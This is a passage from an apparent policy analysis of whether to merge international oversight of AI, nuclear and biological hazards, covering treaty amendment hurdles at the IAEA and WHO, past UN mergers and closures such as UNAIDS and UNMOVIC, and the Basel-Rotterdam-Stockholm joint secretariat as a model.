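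Allies in national governments may be an agency's greatest asset in resisting a merger. Health ministers usually speak for their countries at the WHO's yearly Assembly, while energy ministries and nuclear regulators advise many of the delegates to the IAEA. Foreign and defence ministries handle the biological weapons treaty. A finance ministry that supports a merger to save money may find that another ministry has already promised to oppose it. A government can therefore take one position on the merger in New York and another in Geneva or Vienna.

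### The IAEA's Statute

In a full merger, the IAEA would lose its own board, its control over its budget and its standing as a technical body with one subject. The countries with the most advanced nuclear industries would lose board seats they now get without having to win an election, because each year the outgoing board designates them for the next one.

The IAEA's Statute ties the agency's functions to atomic energy, so giving it general oversight of AI would probably require an amendment. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote at the yearly General Conference and then formal acceptance by two-thirds of all members. Once in force, it binds every member, including those that voted against it, though they may leave.

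Members have changed the composition of the board this way three times, and each change took longer than the one before.

| Amendment approved | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| October 1961 | January 1963 | 16 months |
| September 1970 | June 1973 | 32 months |
| September 1984 | December 1989 | 63 months |
| October 1999 (from 35 seats to 43) | Not in force | 27 years so far |

By the mid-2020s, between 60 and 70 members had accepted the 1999 amendment, a little over half of the roughly 120 it needs. Before it can take effect, members must also agree which regional group each country belongs to, and they have long disagreed about Israel.

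A second amendment from 1999 would let the agency adopt its budget for two years at a time. Although this would save work for the staff and threatens hardly anyone, the amendment is not in force either, because too few governments have formally accepted it. Even if IAEA officials favoured AI work, they could therefore wait decades for the legal power to do it.

Abolishing the IAEA would be harder than amending its Statute. The Non-Proliferation Treaty names the agency as its inspector, and about 180 countries have inspection agreements with it. Amending the treaty requires the votes of a majority of its parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's board, so any one of more than 30 governments could block an amendment.

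Governments could try to avoid this by declaring the merged institution the IAEA's legal successor. But a country that resented inspections could reply that it had never agreed to admit the successor's staff. Iran, which already restricts inspectors, would have an obvious reason to do so. An IAEA official who opposed a full merger for this reason would be defending inspection rights that the world needs, even if the official also had other motives.

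### What the IAEA's head wants

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general and a candidate to succeed Guterres, said at a candidates' debate on 23 July 2026 that the "diffuse way in which models are developed" made an IAEA for AI difficult, according to Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race*. He preferred a collaborative platform where participants would agree on rules of behaviour without holding back innovation.

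Grossi's answer fits James Q. Wilson's theory, since AI inspection would be unfamiliar work with powerful critics. It also fits his position as a candidate, because the United States can veto his appointment and its government rejects a global AI regulator. He was applying to leave the IAEA for a job in which he would oversee the UN's own AI bodies, so he had less reason than most agency heads to protect his agency's jurisdiction.

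He may simply have been right. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) made a similar case from outside the agency, citing the difference between tracking nuclear material and tracking software. It preferred an AI body modelled on the UN's climate science panel, or a larger role for the International Telecommunication Union, which sets standards for radio and telecoms. The argument is weaker for the training of the largest models, because developers use specialised chips in data centres that outsiders can locate. It remains strong for finished models, which are easy to copy.

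Other candidates have been keener on regulating AI. The candidate in AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (16 September 2026) was Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). The same call from Grossi would have looked like a bid for a wider mandate and counted against the idea that agencies resist consolidation, but A-Baki has no agency to enlarge. TASS's *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special body on AI* reports that Olara Otunnu of Uganda wanted a special body to oversee the UN's work on AI, including its safety. That would be a new institution, so his proposal doesn't test how existing ones would react either.

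Grossi has widened the IAEA's work in other directions. In 2020 he launched ZODIAC, a project that helps laboratories detect diseases that pass from animals to people. The agency justified it on the grounds that some of the techniques grew out of nuclear science. In December 2025 the agency also held a symposium in Vienna on AI and nuclear energy, covering subjects such as power for data centres and the use of AI in reactors. Both activities brought it new partners without making it responsible for policing laboratories or AI models. Its leaders seem willing to expand into related fields, but there is no sign that they want to inspect AI developers.

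The IAEA's interest in disease overlaps with the WHO's work. A 1959 agreement requires each to consult the other before starting work on a subject in which the other has a substantial interest. Critics have claimed for years that this lets the IAEA discourage the WHO from studying radiation's harm, especially after the Chernobyl accident. The WHO denies this and has published research on Chernobyl's health effects. In a merged institution, one director could quickly settle a dispute over such research, but outsiders might never learn of it.

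### Why the WHO needs to be a health body

The WHO's constitution gives it the goal of the highest possible level of health for all peoples. Amending the constitution requires a two-thirds vote and then acceptance by two-thirds of members, as at the IAEA. In 1965 the Assembly adopted an amendment, aimed at apartheid South Africa, that would have let it suspend or exclude members that practised racial discrimination. The amendment never took effect, although apartheid lasted about three more decades. A far less political amendment, adopted in 1998 to add two seats to the executive board, took seven years to come into force.

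WHO officials would have a stronger reason than legal difficulty to oppose a merger, because governments that suspected them of looking for weapons might delay outbreak reports and deny access to foreign experts. Governments showed this concern when they rewrote the international health regulations in 2005. An early draft explicitly covered suspected deliberate releases of a pathogen. The final text requires countries to share information about an unusual health event "irrespective of origin or source", which covers an attack without accusing anyone.

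The search for the origin of COVID-19 gives their worry some support. In July 2021 the WHO proposed a second round of studies in China that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China's deputy health minister publicly rejected the plan. The WHO made the request as a health body, so a merger did not cause the refusal, but it suggests how quickly cooperation can suffer once investigators turn to a laboratory. Inspectors from a weapons agency could expect even more resistance.

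Even so, in 2011 the WHO signed an arrangement with the UN's disarmament office to support investigations of alleged biological, chemical or toxin attacks. The UN Secretary-General decides whether to investigate and leads the work, and the WHO can supply medical experts, training and equipment on request.

The UN used this arrangement in Syria in 2013. The Swedish scientist Åke Sellström led a team that included nine experts from the chemical weapons organisation and three from the WHO. They interviewed survivors, took blood and soil samples, and in September confirmed a large-scale attack with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus. The WHO kept its office in the country. But the team had no authority to name the attacker, which probably made it easier for the Syrian government to accept the WHO's participation.

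The WHO contributed expertise to a weapons investigation under a written agreement between two organisations, without having to amend its constitution. This weakens the claim that health and weapons work must stay entirely separate, but it also weakens the case for a full merger.

The WHO's work on AI has focused on medicine. In 2021 it published guidance on the ethics of AI for health, and in 2024 it published guidance on large models that handle text, images and other data. It has also advised countries on preventing the misuse of biological research. WHO officials could plausibly help judge whether an AI model gives dangerous advice about pathogens, but they have not asked to oversee the companies that train AI models.

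If a merger came to a vote, health ministries would probably be the WHO's main defenders. Many depend on it for technical advice and vaccine approvals, and they would see few benefits from nuclear inspections. They could block a constitutional change without campaigning against it, because under the WHO's constitution, as under the IAEA's Statute, a government that does nothing has not accepted the change.

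### A treaty with four staff and nearly 190 owners

The Biological Weapons Convention has almost no organisation that could resist consolidation. Its Implementation Support Unit started with three people, and governments added a fourth post only in 2022. The unit's present mandate ends in 2027, when a review conference must decide by consensus whether to renew it, so one government could end the unit by refusing to agree.

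The ISU's staff might well gain from a merger, which could give them permanent jobs, scientific colleagues and funding for work beyond meetings. They have little freedom to campaign for or against a reform because they are UN officials who serve all the treaty's members.

Members of the biological weapons treaty have much more to lose, including the veto that the consensus rule gives each of them. The United States could also raise the same worries about trade secrets and defensive research as in 2001. Poorer members want the better access to biotechnology that the treaty promises, and they might fear that an institution focused on AI and nuclear materials would neglect that promise.

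Any member of the biological weapons treaty could block moving its Implementation Support Unit to another institution. The move needs no amendment, but under current practice it needs consensus. No member has a legal veto over an amendment to the treaty, which takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, but only for those that do. If Russia, China or the United States did not accept an amendment creating a biological inspectorate, the inspectorate would not cover many of the laboratories that worry the other members.

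Some member states might support the merger because the treaty is so weak. Governments that have wanted biological inspections since the 1990s could see an institution with experienced inspectors as a way around the failed talks. Governments that oppose inspections would probably see this too, and resist the merger harder because of it.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the biological weapons treaty with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not offer to let anyone check AI developers. His promise suggests that the United States does not object to every link between AI and biological oversight, but its later statements leave little doubt that it would object to an international body in charge of both.

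### Earlier attempts to merge, split or close UN bodies

The Pan American Sanitary Organization, which had worked on health in the Americas since 1902, successfully resisted full absorption by the WHO. The WHO's 1946 constitution provided for the older body to be integrated, but its director, Fred Soper, wanted to keep its independence, and many governments in the region agreed. Under a 1949 deal, it became the WHO's regional office but kept its own members, budget and elected director. It still has all three under its current name, the Pan American Health Organization. Soper's staff could not have won this without the WHO constitution's requirement that integration be by mutual consent.

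Governments later took an AIDS programme away from the WHO, which had led the international response to the disease since 1987. Other UN agencies were running their own AIDS projects, and donors complained of competition and duplication. In May 1993 the World Health Assembly asked for a study of a joint programme. The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) approved one in July 1994, and UNAIDS began work in January 1996 with six sponsoring agencies, including the WHO. The WHO lost its leading role despite its expertise, but kept some influence by handling the new programme's administration.

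UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM as the commission inspecting Iraq, was the closest precedent for a standing inspectorate covering several types of weapons. In 2006, three years after the Iraq war began, it still had paid staff in New York and a list of more than 300 trained experts it could call on. That June, an independent commission chaired by Hans Blix, a former head of both UNMOVIC and the IAEA, published *Weapons of Terror*. The report proposed that the Security Council keep a small permanent unit with technical advisers and a roster of inspectors whom the Council could deploy.

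The unit proposed by Blix's commission would have been most useful for biological weapons and missiles, which had no inspectorate of their own, and the commission did not propose that it absorb the IAEA. UNMOVIC's acting head, Demetrius Perricos, also wanted the UN to keep the expertise. But the United States and Britain wanted to end the Council's work on Iraqi disarmament, and Iraq, whose oil revenue paid for UNMOVIC, wanted to stop paying. On 29 June 2007 the Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining, and created no successor.

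UNMOVIC's staff had knowledge that nobody else in the UN had, but they could not save their organisation, which had no large group of governments depending on its services. The IAEA helps more than 100 countries use nuclear technology in hospitals, farming and industry, so its leaders could expect much wider support.

UN Women is the most encouraging example for advocates of merging. A panel on UN reform proposed a single body for women's rights in November 2006, and the General Assembly created UN Women in July 2010. Some developing countries suspected that donors were using the wider reform to gain control. But more than 300 women's organisations campaigned for the new body, and its supporters promised a higher rank for its head and at least $500 million a year, about twice the combined budget of its four predecessors. The staff could expect to gain from the merger, so they had little reason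 to fight it.

UN Women raised only about half the promised amount in its first year, although by 2024 it was spending $669 million. Officials at the IAEA or the WHO would have reason to ask for any similar promise in writing.

### The mergers of the UN80 reform

In March 2025 Guterres launched UN80, a reform meant to make the UN more efficient as its income fell. Many of its larger changes are outside his control. Guy Ryder, who heads the effort, said in June 2026 that intergovernmental bodies would have to decide on 19 draft resolutions, according to El Balad's *مبادرة «الأمم المتحدة 80» تدخل مرحلة حاسمة نحو إصلاح المنظومة وتعزيز الكفاءة*.

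The first merger to pass joined two small training bodies. On 3 September 2026 the General Assembly voted 132 to 4, with one abstention, to merge the UN System Staff College into UNITAR, the UN's training and research institute. Russia asked for a delay until the next session to allow more consultation, according to a UN transcript. Seven countries supported the delay, 60 opposed it and 47 abstained, according to the news agency Kazinform. In the EEAS's *European Union Explanation of Position* (2026), the EU and its member states backed the reform and praised Guterres's efforts to make the UN more efficient.

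UNITAR and the UN System Staff College offered little resistance to the plan for a joint institute. UNITAR's trustees examined it at a special session in June (UNITAR, 2026). A revised report took account of questions from both governing bodies and included a promise to preserve each institute's strengths and mandate. The Staff College welcomed the new institute, which should open on 1 January 2027 (UNSSC, 2026). The General Assembly could transfer the college's staff, property and legal obligations with one resolution. Neither institute conducts inspections, and no government had to ratify the change.

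UNAIDS resisted much harder. In September 2025 Guterres proposed to close it by the end of 2026 and move its expertise into other UN bodies in 2027, a plan quoted in UNAIDS's *Terms Of Reference PCB Working Group on the further transition and integration* (2026). The UNAIDS board had approved a slower transition three months earlier. Within days, leading board members replied in a statement from UNAIDS (2025) that his proposals were not binding and that the governing bodies would decide.

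UNAIDS staff publicly opposed the UN's proposal to close the programme by the end of 2026. Angeli Achrekar, its deputy head, called the proposal "a big shock" and warned that an abrupt closure would hasten the end of the HIV response, according to National Herald's *Global alarm as UN proposes shutting UNAids by end of 2026*. Meanwhile, the secretariat continued with its own plan to cut staff by more than half and reduce the programme's presence from 84 countries to 54. A spokeswoman defended that plan by pointing to approval from the board and ECOSOC, according to DevelopmentAid's *UNAIDS' future in doubt as UN and agency diverge on closure plans*.

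EATG's *UNAIDS board launches new process for transition amid sunset calls* (2025) reports that several countries and more than 1,000 non-governmental organisations also objected to the closure. That December, the UN's deputy head, Amina Mohammed, told the board that the aim was to preserve the mission by spreading the programme's skills across the UN. She presented the closure as a decision for member states, according to *Deputy Secretary-General, Addressing UNAIDS Programme Coordination Board, Highlights Transition Strategy*. The board set up a working group.

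On 26 October 2026 the UNAIDS board unanimously rejected closing the programme and chose a smaller secretariat, with the 11 partner agencies taking more responsibility for technical work (allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026)). It told the programme's director to set up a team to prepare a fully costed plan, so the people who run UNAIDS will have a large part in designing its reform, much as Johnson would expect.

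UNAIDS's leaders accepted deep cuts but fought to keep the programme independent. This is weaker support for James Q. Wilson's view of what agencies value than it appears, because donors had already cut the programme's funds, so its leaders did not freely trade staff for independence. Some of their objections were also convincing. Researchers in Africa use the programme's data to find where HIV is spreading. Nomathemba Chandiwana, a health expert in South Africa, feared that HIV would lose visibility inside a broader health programme. She said prevention was weaker in the Western Cape because the province had no dedicated unit. Biological specialists could make the same argument about a merger with AI oversight.

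The proposed merger of UNFPA and UN Women has taken even longer to settle. In April 2026 an assessment team concluded that it was technically sound, provided that certain conditions protected both bodies' mandates, funding and operations. The team estimated that the completed merger would save $32 million to $38 million a year, before subtracting transition costs. That is less than 2 per cent of the roughly $2.2 billion the two bodies spent in 2024.

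More than 1,400 feminist organisations and individuals asked Guterres to withdraw the merger proposal. They warned that a merger would lose donors, weaken mandates and create a "larger, more exposed target". An unnamed UN employee told Truthdig, in *Is the UN Rolling Back Women's Progress to Pay Its Debts?*, that reformers should look for areas where agencies actually duplicate each other's work. The employee may have feared losing a job, but the assessment team, which favoured a conditional merger, also found little overlap between the two bodies' work. The EU, a donor that supports UN80, encouraged further work on the merger and on other options, according to The Brussels Times' *EU backs UN sexual health agency amid reform calls and crisis challenges*.

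The table compares the UN cases since the 1990s, counting both mergers and closures from the formal proposal or request for a study.

| Proposal | Result | Time | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the WHO's AIDS programme to a joint body | Went through | 2 years 8 months to opening | Governments, in ECOSOC |
| Keep a standing UN weapons unit | Failed | 1 year | Security Council |
| Combine four offices into UN Women | Went through | 3 years 8 months to the vote | General Assembly |
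| Merge the Staff College into UNITAR | Went through | About 1 year to the vote | General Assembly, after both boards commented |
| Close UNAIDS | Failed | 13 months | Its board, with member states voting |
| Merge UNFPA and UN Women | Undecided | More than 14 months so far | Governments, through the boards and the Assembly |

Governments made every final decision in these cases. Staff had the most influence when they offered governments a plan to vote for, as at UNAIDS, and very little when the most powerful states wanted an organisation gone, as at UNMOVIC. The table cannot include mergers that officials quietly talked governments out of before anyone proposed them, so it may understate staff influence.

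All six cases were also legally easier than a full merger of AI, nuclear and biological oversight would be. Governments had created each of these bodies by resolution and could change them the same way. The IAEA and the WHO are based on treaties, and the unratified amendments of 1965 and 1999 suggest that governments' inaction would be a bigger obstacle than officials' self-interest.

The next Secretary-General may care less about mergers than Guterres does, or want different ones. The National reported that Grossi told an audience in London that the UN had too many special representatives and offices, but three of the five permanent members of the Security Council opposed him in the secret poll of 30 November. The Council had not chosen anyone by early December, according to WPXI's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*. Officials who oppose the undecided UN80 mergers may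 only have to wait a few more weeks for Guterres, who sponsored them, to leave office.

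## Partial mergers, and remedies that worsen another hazard

Governments that could not overcome resistance to a full merger might settle for an umbrella body or a joint secretariat, since the existing organisations would have to give up less. They could also keep the organisations separate and add a coordinating council, where their heads would exchange warnings and agree on who leads when a danger falls within more than one organisation's remit. Such a council is not consolidation because it cannot give its members orders, but a merger is justified only if it would work better than the council.

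The table compares the four designs. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

| Design | Agenda crowding | One failure stops all three | Decisions lag behind AI | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full merger | High: one board can move money between hazards, and one head decides what is urgent | High: all oversight depends on one board, treaty and budget | Varies: majority voting would help, but governments could block an AI rule to win a nuclear or health dispute | Very high: the IAEA and the WHO would lose their own treaties and boards |
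| Umbrella body | Medium: each division has its own budget, but all compete for one head's time | Medium: divisions can keep working unless the shared head, legal office or computer network fails | Varies: the AI division could have a faster rule if the founding governments agreed to one | High: both agencies would lose their independence |
| Joint secretariat | Low for money, because each treaty's members set its budget; medium for staff time | Low for political disputes; medium for a failure of the shared staff or computers | Little change: each treaty keeps its decision rule, though joint meetings make it easier to link issues | Medium for small treaty units; high for the IAEA and the WHO, whose founding treaties give each its own staff |
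| Separate bodies with a council | Low inside each body, but the bodies compete for the same donors | Lowest: only shared donors and worldwide shocks connect them | Varies: a new AI body could start with few members, but the council could not settle disputes between bodies | Low: nobody loses a mandate |

### The joint secretariat for chemicals and waste

The Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions took ten years to get a single secretariat. In February 2002 the governing council of UNEP, the UN's environment programme, encouraged treaty secretariats to cooperate more closely. According to IISD's *Building an effective future proof international chemicals and waste regime*, Switzerland proposed one head for all three secretariats in 2006, with support from Norway and Senegal. Other governments did not accept the idea, but they agreed to set up a working group with 15 representatives from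 each treaty.

Boljkovac, Schally and Dodds (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the BRS Conventions Synergies Process*, favour the joint model and describe how it was introduced. In 2008 and 2009 the members of each treaty approved shared legal, financial and computer services on a trial basis. In February 2010 they met together in Bali and agreed to a joint head, at first for two years. They insisted throughout that the changes must not increase costs. The joint head started work in April 2011, and the staffs merged in February 2012.

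Each treaty kept its own members, obligations, decisions and trust fund. In 2025 the Basel Convention had 191 parties, the Stockholm Convention 186 and the Rotterdam Convention 167. Part of the Rotterdam secretariat also stayed out of the merger because it belongs to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in Rome. The FAO complained that nobody had properly involved it in the plan.

*Review of the arrangements adopted pursuant to the "Synergies Decisions"* (Risby and Amador, 2013) evaluated the merger for UNEP and the FAO during its first year. The secretariat estimated that it would save between $2.28 million and $2.55 million in 2012–13 by measures that included ending two senior posts, giving up a floor of offices, travelling less and freezing recruitment. That was about a fifth of the $12.1 million cost of the treaties' joint work programme over the same two years. But the evaluators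 could not check the estimate because the secretariat gave them no baseline. Mexico had asked for a comparison of the old and new costs. Some members also pointed out that the new structure needed four more branch chiefs.

Most of the staff supported the merger, but many worried about their jobs and some left. Staff had to learn new roles and write 77 standard procedures, and the joint programme fell behind. Many of them thought it was unrealistic to reorganise and carry out a full programme at the same time, while the secretariat officially blamed a lack of money. The reorganisation seems to have taken attention from all three treaties for a while. No treaty gained at another's expense, so this was not agenda crowding. IISD's *What to Expect at the 2025 Conferences of the Parties* (2025) suggests that the joint meetings give the Basel Convention more time for technical work.

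Risby and Amador found no substantive evidence that the merger had reduced people's exposure to hazardous chemicals, though it was too early to expect any. A second official review, by the consultancy Moore Stephens in 2016, drew on 100 interviews and about 150 survey responses and made 40 recommendations, according to the BRS Conventions' *2017 Review of arrangements*. Boljkovac and colleagues, who advocate the model and so have no reason to play down its success, report that this review found clear benefits, but that the gains were mainly incremental and managerial.

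### How disputes spread between the chemicals treaties

The three treaties have held their main meetings together since 2013. Boljkovac and colleagues say this helps small delegations, which can make one trip instead of three. *Experimenting with TripleCOPs* (Allan, Downie and Templeton, 2018) found that countries with large delegations have several advantages in the joint format. Both can be true because a country with two delegates saves on travel but cannot follow simultaneous sessions on three treaties.

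In May 2025 one regional dispute left seats empty under all three treaties, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) describes. Two Central and Eastern European countries blocked their region's candidates for the treaties' committees. The regional group held a vote, but Russia objected that the group had never agreed to vote. The president of the Basel meeting ruled that she had received no nominations, and Czechia and Ukraine challenged the ruling. Russia then asked for a secret ballot and a check on whether enough countries were present. Too few were present, so the ruling stood.

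The joint meeting may not have caused this failure, because the same countries could have had the same dispute at three separate meetings. But separate meetings months apart would have given them two more chances to settle it. Allan, Downie and Templeton had warned that the joint format created new opportunities for brinkmanship and obstruction. They also found that developing countries could use their strength in one treaty to advance their concerns in another, so linking the treaties can also help governments that aren't trying to block agreement.

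Keeping decisions separate did contain another dispute. At the same 2025 meetings, the Stockholm Convention's members agreed to end the production and use of the pesticide chlorpyrifos, with temporary exemptions. The Rotterdam Convention's members could not agree even to list it among the chemicals that require an importing country's informed consent. One country can block such a listing. If a single treaty with that rule had covered both questions, the objectors could have stopped the ban as well.

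The chemicals treaties were an easy case for a joint secretariat. Their subjects overlap, since waste covered by the Basel Convention can contain chemicals that the Stockholm Convention bans. Most of the staff already worked for UNEP in Geneva, and they organised meetings and training, so no country had to give them access to secret laboratories. The closest equivalent for AI, nuclear and biological oversight would be to combine the biological weapons treaty's four-person unit with the staff who support the UN's AI panel, since both already belong to the UN Secretariat. That would leave out the IAEA and the WHO, which have nearly all the money and staff.

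### When one remedy undoes another

Ring-fencing protects biology's money in normal times but can leave the division short in an emergency. Suppose a merged body again has 60 units for nuclear work, 25 for biology and 15 for AI, and an outbreak requires 10 more for biology. Under a strict ring-fence, the director would have to ask donors for all 10. A rule that let a division borrow up to 10 per cent of the others' budgets would provide 7.5 units immediately. But if AI had the most emergencies, biology might lend money every year and wait for repayment.

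A reserve that governments fill in advance would avoid this problem. The WHO set up an emergency fund in 2015, after its slow response to Ebola in West Africa, and can release money from it within a day. But some money sits idle in quiet years, and donors have to keep refilling the fund.

Majority voting speeds up decisions but may drive away the states that lose. In September 2018 the International Whaling Commission voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to allow commercial whaling again. Japan left the following June and resumed whaling in its own waters. The Commission deals only with whales, so Japan stopped cooperating on just one subject. A state that left a merged body over AI could also stop cooperating on nuclear and biological hazards.

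Japan's earlier withdrawal from the League of Nations suggests that some technical cooperation might survive a country's departure. In February 1933 the League voted 42 to 1 to adopt a report condemning Japan's conduct in Manchuria, and Japan announced its withdrawal the next month. But Japan continued to work with the League's health and drug-control bodies until 1938. A merged institution could try to keep this possible by letting countries leave one division and stay in another, though it would then work more like a joint secretariat.

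Governments could also let outvoted states opt out of a rule. In 2023 members of the Rotterdam Convention considered a new annex for chemicals that a few countries had blocked, with controls that would apply only to countries that accepted them. Allan, Jackson and colleagues (2023) called this a "coalition of the willing" approach. The proposal narrowly missed the required three-fourths majority. The annex could have helped the countries that joined, by having them exchange information about the chemicals they traded with one another. But an AI rule that the United States or China opted out of would miss many of the most capable models.

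Firewalls keep a failure in one division from spreading, but they remove much of the saving that justified the merger. Suppose three agencies have budgets of 100 units each, and each spends 20 of those units on administration. If a merger cuts administrative costs by 30 per cent, it saves 18 of the 300 units, or 6 per cent. But if firewalls require each division to have its own computer network, security staff and lawyers, and these make up two-thirds of administrative costs, the divisions can share only the remaining third. The same 30 per cent cut then saves 6 units, or 2 per cent.

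A strict firewall would also keep AI and biology specialists from working together on models that could help design a pathogen. That collaboration is a better reason to merge than cheaper accounting. The divisions could share the results of tests on these models while keeping nuclear sites' confidential information separate. Someone would still have to decide which information was safe to share, and inspected countries would want a say in that decision.

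Leaving existing mandates alone reduces resistance but preserves duplication. The Basel and Stockholm conventions each had a network of regional centres that gave training and advice. Risby and Amador thought two networks seemed to contradict the purpose of the merger. In 2026, Boljkovac and colleagues still counted 14 Basel centres and 17 Stockholm centres, with only eight belonging to both networks. In practice, most of the centres now help with all three conventions, so the duplication may be less wasteful than it looks.

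### A major state loses a vote on AI

In a hypothetical case, a large country pays a fifth of the dues for overseeing all three hazards. The other members outvote it and adopt a rule that lets international inspectors examine AI models before release. The country stops paying and bars the inspectors. The table shows what happens under two designs, using the same budget of 60, 25 and 15 units and assuming that a full merger spreads the loss in proportion to each share of the budget.

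| Effect | Full merger | Joint secretariat |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear money lost | 12 units | None |
| Biological money lost | 5 units | None |
| AI money lost | 3 units | 3 units |
| Nuclear inspectors' access | The ban on the institution's staff includes them | Their separate agreement stays in force |
| Vote after two years without paying | Lost on all three hazards | Lost on AI only |

In a full merger, the loss of nuclear inspections inside the country would be small if it were a recognised nuclear power, because inspectors visit few sites there and do so by voluntary agreement. If it had enrichment plants but no nuclear weapons, other countries would lose their main assurance that it was not building them. The missing 12 units would also mean fewer inspections in countries that had nothing to do with the dispute.

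Disease reporting would suffer less visibly. Under the WHO's health regulations, a country must report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Countries would still have that duty under a merged body, but health officials whose government had stopped dealing with it might wait for permission to report. Other countries could then learn of the outbreak from the press or from sick travellers. The biological division would also have 5 units less to respond with.

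The last row assumes that the institution has a rule like the UN's, where a member usually loses its vote once it owes two years of dues. Under a full merger, the country would then lose its vote on nuclear and health matters too, so it would have less reason to come back.

With a joint secretariat, the AI treaty would struggle financially, but the other two would keep their income. The AI treaty might fall behind on its share of the cost of common lawyers and computers. If these services cost 12 units and each treaty paid in proportion to its budget, the AI treaty would owe 1.8 units. Losing a fifth of that would leave a gap of 0.36 units, which the other treaties could easily cover. The country's health ministry would probably continue to report outbreaks, because its government would have no quarrel with the health treaty.

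However, a joint secretariat would not keep the dispute entirely separate, and it would limit the damage only if the country wanted to limit the dispute. The country might distrust nuclear inspectors who had the same director as the AI inspectors it had just barred. It could also use the consensus rule to block decisions on biological weapons until other governments reopened the AI rule. Or it could leave all three treaties, as the United States left dozens of international bodies in January 2026.

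A full merger might have discouraged the country from breaking off cooperation, just as it might have kept the United States in the WHO.

### What it costs to keep the bodies separate

Supporters of consolidation can reply that separate bodies cause problems every year, even without a crisis, because they leave gaps in oversight and compete for the same donors. One gap is the use of AI to design biological weapons. In 2025 the General Assembly limited the UN's AI panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military uses of AI, and the biological weapons treaty's staff cannot test AI models. A coordinating council could decide which body should raise the alarm, but could not give that body the staff or legal power to act.

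Merging the staff would not necessarily close such a gap. The Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions still cover largely different chemicals, and the Basel Convention does not cover the chemicals listed under Rotterdam, according to IISD. A joint secretariat can point out these gaps, but only the members can extend the treaties to fill them.

The chemicals treaties also offer limited support for the argument about donors. Boljkovac and colleagues say joint fund-raising reduced competing requests and made funding more predictable, but acknowledge that the total did not necessarily grow. Risby and Amador had found no tangible progress towards regular international funding for the Basel and Rotterdam conventions. A single request for AI, nuclear and biological work would save donors time, but they might not give more.

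Biodiversity treaties show the weakness of coordination without a merger. Their secretariats have a liaison group, the wider UN has an environment management group, and governments have met since 2019 in an informal series called the Bern Process. Boljkovac and colleagues still see duplicate reporting and poorly aligned funding. In March 2026 they proposed extending the chemicals model to the three biodiversity treaties that UNEP administers, as part of the UN80 reform. Sharing offices would be harder than it was for the chemicals treaties, because the secretariats are in Montreal, Geneva and Bonn. In December 2025 the UN Environment Assembly had made a milder request, for continued support for the Bern Process.

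### Whether one institution can lead on AI

Some researchers doubt that a single institution could lead even on AI alone. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) developed this view in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, drawing on a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University's AI governance researchers held in July 2024. They argue that no one body can bring the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks because the requirements conflict. Involving many governments gives a report more political weight but slows it down. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes it more rigorous but leaves out the newest findings, many of which companies keep secret. They cite the UN's climate panel as a slow process, since 195 governments approve its summaries line by line and each report typically takes five to seven years.

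Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. Governments would help write a broad UN report on AI's risks and benefits, while independent scientists at another institution would report every year on the most advanced systems. The two bodies would share some experts and hold joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other. If only one report were possible, they thought a UN-led one would probably be the most viable.

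Two reports now exist, though not quite in the form Pouget and colleagues wanted. The second full edition of the independent report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026. The UN panel's experts must also report every year, and governments do not approve their text line by line. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific UN process could weaken the discussion of AI's risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The two groups of experts duplicate some work because they report on overlapping subjects each year. But each may notice what the other has missed, which could be worth the modest extra cost.

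The argument against a single scientific report applies less well to inspections. Readers can compare two reports that disagree, but a developer facing two inspectorates with different rules could play one against the other. The case for a single AI inspectorate is therefore stronger than the case for a single report. That case does not extend to nuclear plants or virus laboratories, because other specialists would have to inspect them.

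Nabil would start with AI projects inside existing UN agencies, such as technical standards work at the International Telecommunication Union, and create specialised bodies later. If governments instead created the new AI institution they were urged to explore in the September 2026 call, it could sign agreements with the IAEA, the WHO and the biological weapons treaty's members on who warns whom. The WHO and the UN's disarmament office signed a similar agreement in 2011 for investigations of alleged attacks.
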